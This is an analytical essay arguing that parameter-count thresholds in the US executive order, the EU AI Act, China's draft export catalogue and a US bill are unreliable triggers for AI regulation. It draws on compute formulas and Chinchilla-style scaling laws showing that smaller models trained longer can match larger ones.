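# Why parameter-count thresholds fail as triggers for AI regulation

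## What a parameter count measures and what a legal trigger needs

A parameter-count threshold is a rule that applies legal duties once an AI model has more than a stated number of parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A modern language model has billions of them. Several laws and proposals since 2023 have used the count to help define which models deserve special attention, on the reasoning that bigger models are more capable and more capable models can do more damage. Judging that reasoning requires knowing what the count measures and what legislators need from a number that triggers legal duties.

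### Counting parameters

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the parameters are the numbers the model multiplies by. They start out random. During training, software feeds the model text, measures its error in predicting each next token (usually as the "loss"), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold what the model has learned.

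The number of parameters in a model normally stays the same during training, because designers set it beforehand when they choose the model's shape. In a transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, the count depends mainly on the number of layers and their width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the arithmetic. A standard layer has four square grids of parameters, each width by width, for moving information between tokens. It has two more grids, each four times as large, for processing each token separately. Together these hold 12 × width² parameters, so the whole model has roughly 12 × layers × width². OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives about 1.47 billion parameters.

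Kaplan and colleagues also found that the arrangement of a given number of parameters matters surprisingly little. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer design. That is a fair reason to use the parameter count as a summary of a model's size. But the comparison held the training data fixed, and the count doesn't measure training. A model has the same number of parameters before training, when their values are random, as it does afterward.

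A model's parameters are easy to count. They are stored in a file as arrays of known dimensions, and anyone who has the file can add up the sizes with a few lines of code, without running the model. Researchers disagree, however, on whether to include the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in a language model's vocabulary. In GPT-2 the embeddings add about 5.5%. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a range of small experimental models under both conventions. Leaving out the embeddings shrinks the smallest from 5.2 million parameters to 0.33 million, but the largest only from 902 million to 826 million. The choice rarely matters at the sizes that interest legislators, though a careful drafter would still specify the convention.

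### From parameters to training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. For scale, one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

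For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with repeats counting each time. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four more. Two carry the error signal back to the previous layer, and two work out the correction to the parameter and add it to a tally. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that a "frozen"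 parameter, which training leaves unchanged, takes only four operations in total because the two correction operations drop out.

For a model with one billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A single A100 would need about 32 weeks at full speed, and much longer in practice, since training runs typically reach only 20% to 60% of a chip's rated speed.

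The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, but for most models this hardly matters. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

C depends on the number of tokens processed as well as the parameter count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, include worked examples from real but unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and processed 3.3 trillion tokens, for 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but processed 36 trillion tokens, for 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model therefore took about 1.7 times as much computation.

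Parameter count could stand in for compute if all developers used the same architecture and the ratio of tokens to parameters that gets the most out of a given compute budget. Legislators could then calculate one from the other and use whichever was more convenient. Heim and Koessler observe that developers can be expected to aim for that ratio, but the Commission's two examples don't fit this picture very well. The larger model was trained on about 870 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on 60,000.

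### What a trigger for legal duties has to do

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds the value under more scrutiny. Such rules are common. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Employers with ten or fewer workers are partly exempt from keeping injury logs. Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead.

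The lead rule is the easy case because lead itself causes the harm. Parameters are not harmful in themselves, so a trigger for AI rules has to use an indirect indicator of harm, and that indicator must meet several requirements.

A legal trigger has to track risk. One that tracks it badly covers harmless models, whose developers then pay for compliance that protects nobody, and misses dangerous ones.

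The measure used as a legal trigger has to be available early, ideally before training starts. The California group calls this "determination time". If a developer learns only after release that a model is in scope, it is too late to require care with the training data or good security for the weights during training. Parameter count meets this requirement very well because designers choose it first. Capability test results are available only once there is something to test.

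An outsider must be able to check whether a model meets a legal trigger. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the California group cites as a warning, let employers decide for themselves whether they were covered, and the result was widespread "null compliance". How easily an outsider can check a parameter count depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can check it in minutes if the weights are open to download, but if the developer keeps them on its own servers, an outsider has to take the developer's word unless a regulator has the power to inspect. Compute leaves more evidence, because the companies that run data centres know how many chips a customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues point out that these companies could confirm a rough total without learning anything about the model's design.

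A legal trigger has to be hard to evade, which depends mostly on what a developer must give up to get under the threshold. If the only way under is to build a weaker model, evasion achieves much of what legislators wanted. But a threshold that developers can avoid without losing capability will mostly catch those who overlooked it.

A legal trigger also has to stay meaningful as technology changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes steady algorithmic progress, which keeps lowering the compute needed for any given ability, as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Developers can also shift compute from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. A parameter threshold would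 miss this shift too, because longer reasoning adds no parameters.

Heim and Koessler add that, for fairness, a good metric should rise with the developer's resources, so that the burden falls on companies able to carry it.

These demands conflict. The quantities that can be measured easily and early tend to be inputs, which are only distantly related to harm. Legislators care about risk, which is the hardest to measure. Heim and Koessler propose matching the duty to the quality of the trigger. A crude metric can reasonably decide who must notify a regulator or run some tests, but better evidence should decide who must do anything more burdensome. This seems right, and it means that a trigger can be judged only together with the duty it imposes. A parameter count might be tolerable as grounds for requiring a form even if it would be hopeless as grounds for banning a model.

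### Stand-ins, and what happens when they become targets

A legislator who uses an input such as training compute or parameter count to identify dangerous models is relying on a chain of proxies. In Heim and Koessler's account, training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Loss can fall smoothly while an ability seems to appear suddenly, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and power companies can defend themselves. Using parameter count adds another link to the chain, because it must first serve as a proxy for training compute or something like it.

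Each imperfect link weakens the chain. Suppose each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which would be quite strong, and suppose the relations were linear and each quantity affected the next only through the chain. The correlation from end to end would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and a fourth link of the same strength would lower it to 0.41. These figures are invented for illustration. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, likewise warns that legal definitions that stack one proxy on another are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

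One reason parameter counts stop being a reliable guide to capability is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose that parameter counts and capability rise together for some years, while nobody has any reason to care about the count for its own sake. Then a law attaches duties to models above some number of parameters. Developers who want capability without the duties start looking for ways to get it with fewer parameters. They need not be acting in bad faith, any more than a driver who buys a smaller car when fuel taxes go up. The old correlation becomes less reliable because it arose before developers had this incentive.

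A threshold is harder to game when its measure is closely tied to capability. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is fairly robust because a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, ordinarily gets a worse model. They are less sure about parameter count because techniques such as pruning, which removes parameters from a model after training, can lower it without necessarily lowering capability.

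The United States used a similar threshold in the 1990s, when it controlled exports of powerful computers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, sales to countries of concern needed a licence above 28,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that the system was ineffective. The limit applied to individual machines, so a buyer could link many slower, uncontrolled ones to get more power than it allowed.

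Ordinary computers were also getting faster, so the government kept raising the threshold. In January 2002 the President announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The increase kept everyday machines out of the licensing system but did not address the linking of machines. In 2004 a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a different measure, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) gives the threshold in a new unit, weighted teraflops. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls were ineffective at best for several years in between. The California group concludes from this history that AI regulators need the power to replace the metric as well as adjust its value.

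Heim and Koessler have scored the parameter count against most of these tests, in what they call a first-pass ranking. They rate it high for ease of measurement and for verification by outsiders, which seems right for models with open weights but generous for the rest. They agree that it is available before development. They rate it medium for difficulty of evasion and low to medium for correlation with risk, compared with high and medium for training compute. They say that many of their points need empirical work, and a good deal of relevant evidence now exists from controlled experiments and from the models that companies have released.

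## Laws and proposals that count parameters

Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and China have each put a parameter count into a text about advanced AI. The counts range from one billion to two trillion. None of the three made the count the only test for a legal duty. American drafters used it as one condition among several. EU legislators used it once as a sign that a model is versatile and once as a factor for officials to weigh. Chinese officials have proposed it as one of three triggers, any of which would be enough by itself. The exact wording matters because an unreliable measure causes different problems in each of these roles.

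### The American executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on the safe development and use of AI. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five conditions. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of its own training data), contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it did.

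The order listed three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software weaknesses automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

Because the drafters joined the five conditions with "and", the parameter clause set a minimum that every covered model had to meet. A model with 7 billion parameters fell outside the definition even if it could help a novice make a pathogen. The minimum was also unclear, since "at least tens of billions" could start at 10 billion or at 20 billion.

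The exact parameter minimum in Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model had very little effect on who had to report. The order imposed reporting duties on companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to do so, but it left the Commerce Department to define and keep updating the technical conditions for reporting. Until Commerce did that, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, treats this interim test as a second definition of "dual-use foundation model" and points out that compute was its only criterion for general-purpose models.

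The two definitions were far apart. By the formula from the previous section, Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, must have processed about 15.6 trillion tokens. A dense model trained on the same amount of text would need just over a trillion parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is at least 50 times the order's floor. A dense model with 30 billion parameters, above the floor on either reading, would use about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or one thirty-sixth of the interim threshold. Any language model large enough to trigger the reporting duty would therefore also have cleared the parameter floor.

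Biological models were the exception, because they could reach their lower threshold of 10^23 operations with fewer than "tens of billions" of parameters. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of DNA would have done so. Its developer would still have had to report, because the interim test applied to "any model", regardless of size.

The broad definition did set the scope of some government work. Biden asked the Commerce Department to study dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the study in July 2024. The study advised the government to monitor such models but did not recommend restricting them. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule, which again used 10^26 operations as the threshold for training runs, but never made it final. President Donald Trump revoked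 Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The parameter clause had been in force for less than fifteen months, and the order's reporting requirement had never depended on it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models in two tiers, and the parameter count appears in both.

The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model. The binding definition, in Article 3, requires that a model display "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it includes no parameter count. The count appears in recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which are not binding. According to recital 98, parameter count is one way among others to determine generality, and models with "at least a billion of parameters" should count as general if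 their developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale.

The legislators used size here as evidence of breadth, whereas the American drafters used it in a definition of dangerous models. A billion parameters is a low threshold for breadth. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, and few people would call it competent at a wide range of tasks today. Strictly read, the recital is a reason to treat larger models as general, but it leaves open the status of a model with 900 million parameters.

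The duties in this tier are fairly light. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures can justify modest duties would make some imprecision tolerable here. The European Commission nonetheless replaced the billion-parameter figure with a compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, in its 2025 guidelines.

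The upper tier consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers must also evaluate them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when doing so.

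Annex XIII lists seven criteria, starting with the number of parameters. The others are the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, reach among businesses in the EU, and the number of registered end-users. Under the annex, officials presume business reach to be high at 10,000 registered business users, but there is no such figure for parameters and no rule for weighing one criterion against another. A high parameter count can therefore support a designation but doesn't settle it, and a model with a low count can still be designated. The count matters only for models below 10^25 FLOP that the Commission has chosen to examine.

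As algorithms and hardware improve, the Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators. It can also update the criteria in Annex XIII. It cannot change the figure of one billion parameters, which is in a recital that only the legislators can rewrite. But the recital isn't binding, and the Commission could introduce a different measure through its own guidelines.

### China's draft export catalogue

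The newest of these laws and proposals gives the parameter count the most weight. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to revise the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under licence. The official text, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (新华网, 2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26.

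The technical criteria are in an annex. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, reports that the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- a computation of at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capabilities at the world's leading level, meaning a place in the global top ten.

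The draft also classifies models by their training data, whatever their size. It would ban exports of models that offer services after training on what Chinese law calls "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data".

Press accounts differ on whether the draft contains the figure of 2 trillion parameters. Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, reported on the day of the announcement that the draft left the threshold for a later version, and attributed the figure to Bloomberg. The same day, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), led with the figure, and 荣 lists it beside the other two tests. The Chinese accounts are the better guide, partly because the commerce ministry has stated that most of the listed technologies come with specific technical indicators.

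荣 gives the size test as "参数量≥20000亿" ("parameter quantity ≥ 2 trillion"), without specifying total or active parameters. The difference is large for a sparse model, which stores many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The total is the more natural reading because developers advertise that figure, and 荣 applies the test to advertised figures, placing three Chinese models above the threshold and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, below it.

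A model that uses 2 trillion parameters for every token reaches 10^26 FLOP after 8.3 trillion training tokens, about half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If the size test counted only active parameters, almost every model that met it would also meet the compute test, and the ministries would have had little reason to write it. A sparse model's training compute depends on its active parameters, so one that stores 2 trillion and uses 100 billion at a time would need roughly 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The size test therefore mainly adds large sparse models that took relatively little compute to train. Experiments are needed to determine whether such models are as capable as their total parameter counts suggest.

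Meeting one of the tests restricts the transfer of a model's technology abroad but not ordinary use of the model. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad counts as exporting technology, while letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface does not. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the controls. Companies that deploy a model on their own cloud servers overseas, or release it as open source, can get automatic licences, which the spokesperson described as practically immediate. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

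DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not meet the size test, but it would meet the third test because it has been counted among the global top ten. It escapes restriction only because its weights are already public.

The ministries took comments until 15 November 2026, but from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology listed in the annex must first register with the commerce ministry. This applies to sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, and changes that put a Chinese technology under a foreign owner or controller, including deals already under way. Exporters must provide their own and the recipient's details, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The size test was thus enforceable before the catalogue became law, and exporting a model with 2 trillion parameters can require registration even if the model meets no other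 test. Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, because officials can refuse a licence, so the crudeness of the size test matters more when it determines who needs a licence.

### An American bill with a lower number

In December 2023 Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in the US House of Representatives. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and how their models work. The bill borrowed much of its definition of a foundation model from the executive order issued two months earlier, but said such a model would *generally* contain at least a billion parameters. Because "generally" made the number a description of the typical model instead of a minimum, a company with a smaller model couldn't be sure it was exempt, and the Commission couldn't rely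 on the number alone to show that a company was covered. The duties depended on a separate test of how widely people used the model. The bill never left committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### How the role of the count changes its errors

The table sorts the texts by what the count does in each.

| Text | Parameter count | Role of the count | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
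| US Executive Order 14110 | "at least tens of billions" | One of five conditions, all required | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | "at least a billion" | Evidence of generality, combined with large-scale training | Since August 2024, as guidance to interpretation |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | No figure | One of seven factors to weigh | Since August 2024 |
| China's draft export catalogue | 2 trillion | One of three tests, any of which is enough | Catalogue in draft; registration duty since October 2026 |
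| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Generally at least a billion | One of several conditions | Never |

The kind of error a parameter count causes depends on its role in the rule. Where the count is a required condition, as in the executive order, the main risk is missing dangerous models. The other conditions screen out large harmless models, but a small dangerous model is exempt even if it meets all of them. Where the count is one of several sufficient tests, as in China, the main risk is covering harmless models. Another test can catch a small, capable model, but a large, mediocre one is covered on size alone. A rule with the count as its only trigger would make both errors. Weighing the count as one factor among others reduces both, but leaves developers unsure whether a model is covered until officials decide.

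The American design is therefore more vulnerable than the Chinese one to evidence of small models matching large ones, and less vulnerable to evidence of large models with modest abilities.

How easily these errors can be repaired depends on who can change the number. The Institute for Law & AI explains that agencies can revise a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute, though a statute carries more democratic legitimacy and stands up better in court. China's ministries control their own catalogue and have revised it several times since 2001. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints an official question-and-answer text in which the commerce ministry promised to drop technologies that are no longer advanced. Doing so would account for models growing larger, much as Washington kept raising its limits on computer exports, but not for models becoming more capable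 at a given size, which would require a lower number.

### Why drafters reached for the count

Numerical thresholds appeal to lawmakers because companies can check whether a law applies to them. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if a law targeted "frontier models" without defining the term, some companies would comply with rules that did not apply to them and others would break the law by accident. In the executive order's broad definition, size is the only condition that anyone could express as a number, even loosely. The other four call for judgement about data, versatility or danger.

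In the same official text, China's commerce ministry said the technical indicators draw a clear boundary for companies and make the policy easier to enforce. The top-ten test doesn't give companies a clear boundary, because a developer settles the parameter count at the design stage and can't know then how many competitors will outrank the finished model.

The second attraction of a parameter count is that it can back up another measure. The Institute for Law & AI, like Heim and Koessler, prefers training compute to parameter count, but says backup metrics can be useful even when they partly duplicate the main one. This argument is strongest for export controls, where the weights themselves often cross the border. Someone who has the weights can count them but cannot tell from the file how much computation went into training. A very large model is also conspicuous, since two trillion parameters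 stored at 16 bits each fill about four terabytes. Officials may well have had this in mind, though the argument applies only if they get to see the file.

Clear boundaries and easy checking have nothing to do with danger, and many numbers that no legislator would think of using, such as the size of a model's vocabulary, share them. Drafters chose parameters because of a belief that larger models are more capable, which was already present in the language they inherited. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on broad data "at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks. The executive order and recital 98 both echo that description, and both replace or supplement the vague idea of scale with a number of parameters. The belief had good evidence behind it at the time. Kaplan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that loss falls steadily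 as language models grow, provided that the data and compute grow with them. Their results led developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, and for a couple of years the strongest models were usually among the biggest.

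## Scaling laws: how a smaller model trained longer can match a larger one

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use a tenfold increase in compute to build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. By 2022, models that fit this pattern included OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Each was trained on at most 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter.

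Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute budget and varied the model size to find the one with the lowest loss. At each of nine budgets, the loss fell and then rose as models grew, because a model too large for its budget gets too little training. The best size and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

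Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their 2022 result and Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 result partly to method. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training length for every model and measured some losses partway through. Later researchers have offered other explanations, including that Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their parameter counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews these explanations. It also retested the 2022 guidance and found it robust.

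DeepMind then tried the new recipe at full scale. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tests. A threshold of 100 billion parameters set that spring would have exempted Chinchilla while covering the three weaker models.

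### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable.

The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited size. A model with N parameters falls short of the ideal even after perfect training, but the shortfall shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by the exponent α. At a typical α of 0.35, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the penalty.

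B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, and it shrinks in the same way as the number of tokens grows.

Because the formula adds the two penalties together, a smaller model can match a larger one when longer training lowers its training penalty enough to offset its larger size penalty. This has a limit, because the size penalty doesn't depend on D. The loss stays above E + A/N^α however long the model trains.

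The same formula gives the best split of a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so at a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger gets 1% fewer tokens. The split is best when a small swap in either direction gains nothing, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. With the constants in the next paragraph, this comes to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Models near that ratio are called "compute-optimal", or Chinchilla-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that the ratio is optimal only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. The ratio does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards.

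Getting the constants right took a second attempt. Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit of the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with their other experiments and with Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got about 20. The fitting software had stopped too early the first time, as one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper later confirmed. The corrected formula is:

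L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### Matching a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer wants a smaller model that is as good as one with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The larger model's size penalty is 0.0815 and its training penalty is 0.0752, for a combined penalty of 0.1567. Its loss is 1.974.

A model with 30 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.1094. To reach the same loss, its training penalty can be at most 0.1567 − 0.1094 = 0.0473. Solving for D gives about 5.0 trillion tokens. The smaller model is less than half the size of the larger one but needs 3.6 times as many tokens, so training it takes about 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, 1.5 times the larger model's 5.9 × 10^23.

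The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Size penalty | Tokens needed for a loss of 1.974 | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.081 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 50 billion | 0.092 | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 |
| 30 billion | 0.109 | 5.0 trillion | 166 | 1.5 |
| 20 billion | 0.126 | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 |
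| 15 billion | 0.139 | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 12 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | No amount is enough | – | – |

A model with 50 billion parameters needs only 6% more training compute to match one with 70 billion. For smaller models, the compute needed rises steeply and becomes infinite at about 10.7 billion parameters, where the size penalty alone equals the full 0.1567.

So the number of parameters sets a lower limit on the loss but does not determine it. With these constants, a model with 20 billion parameters cannot have a loss much below 1.94, but it could match a 70-billion-parameter model or be far worse. For a legal threshold, this means that a very low count is some evidence that a model is weak, but a high count is hardly evidence that it is strong.

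The floor is uncertain. With unlimited data, the 10-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 1.978, which is 0.004 above the target. That gap is smaller than the error of about 0.01 in the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues read off the chart. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the same model does match the target, after about 25 trillion tokens.

Defenders of parameter counts can fairly point out that the 70-billion-parameter model stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, and that its developer could have trained it longer too. If it had trained on 14.7 trillion tokens, or 210 per parameter, a smaller model would need at least about 27 billion parameters to match it, however much data it trained on. Size matters more when all models train for a long time, so the formula supports a loose link between size and quality among models with similar training. But a parameter threshold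 applies to all models, and their training varies widely.

### Why developers over-train on purpose

By the 20-token rule, training the 30-billion-parameter model above on 166 tokens per parameter wastes compute. This is over-training, which means training far past the ratio that gives the lowest loss for the training compute used. Developers over-train because they also pay to run the model.

Answering a question takes only the forward pass, so it costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token that the model reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add this to the cost of training. If T is the number of tokens that the model will process for its users over its lifetime, the total is:

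6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

N appears in both terms and D in only one, so as T grows, total compute is minimized by a smaller N and a larger D. In the worked example, the 30-billion model takes an extra 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train but uses 8 × 10^10 fewer FLOP than the larger model on every token it handles. These savings offset the extra training compute after 3.9 trillion tokens, which a service handling ten billion tokens a day reaches in about 13 months. After 100 trillion tokens, the smaller model will have used less than half as much compute in total, including training.

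Sardana and colleagues calculated which model size minimizes the total compute for training and use at various levels of demand. If users will send 10 trillion tokens, a developer who wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which cuts total compute by 28%. At low demand, the compute-optimal rule is still about right.

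These figures understate the financial case for training a smaller model longer. Chips can fall to about 1% of their rated speed when they generate an answer one token at a time, far below their speed in training, so each FLOP costs far more money. At a demand of 2 trillion tokens, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality. This assumes that a developer can forecast demand before training starts, which is hard, and that users would send the same requests to either model.

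The trade-off between model size and training length changes again if the model makes several attempts at each question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same compute for answering, so smaller models got more attempts, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. A model with probability p of solving a question in one attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it in k attempts. Smaller models have a lower p, but they get a higher k from the same compute.

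Roberts and colleagues compared models trained with the same compute, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best over-trained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9% of the questions. The best model near the Chinchilla ratio had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3%. Their budget gave the small model about 27 tries and the large one about two. The over-trained models won on all eight tasks, and they still won on the three tasks where further training on the task itself was possible.

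The experiment is limited because no model reached a billion parameters and several scores were below 2%. It also counts a right answer as a success even if no one could pick it out from the wrong ones. That matters less when answers are easy to check, as with code that either runs or doesn't. A person trying to break into a computer system usually finds out at once whether an attempt succeeded, so a small model with many tries could be a good deal more dangerous at this task than its single-try score suggests.

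Developers would build smaller models and train them longer even if no regulator counted parameters, because their reasons for doing so are unrelated to the law. A parameter threshold would only give them another reason.

### Tokens per parameter in recent models

Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1 trillion tokens and the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion. For Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, it used 15 trillion, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

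Other developers have followed. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training every model in the family on over 30 trillion tokens, then on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a different number of training tokens for each model size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a sparse model, so the table gives its total and active parameters separately.

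| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 520 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | about 35 trillion | 1,100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | about 35 trillion | 4,400 |
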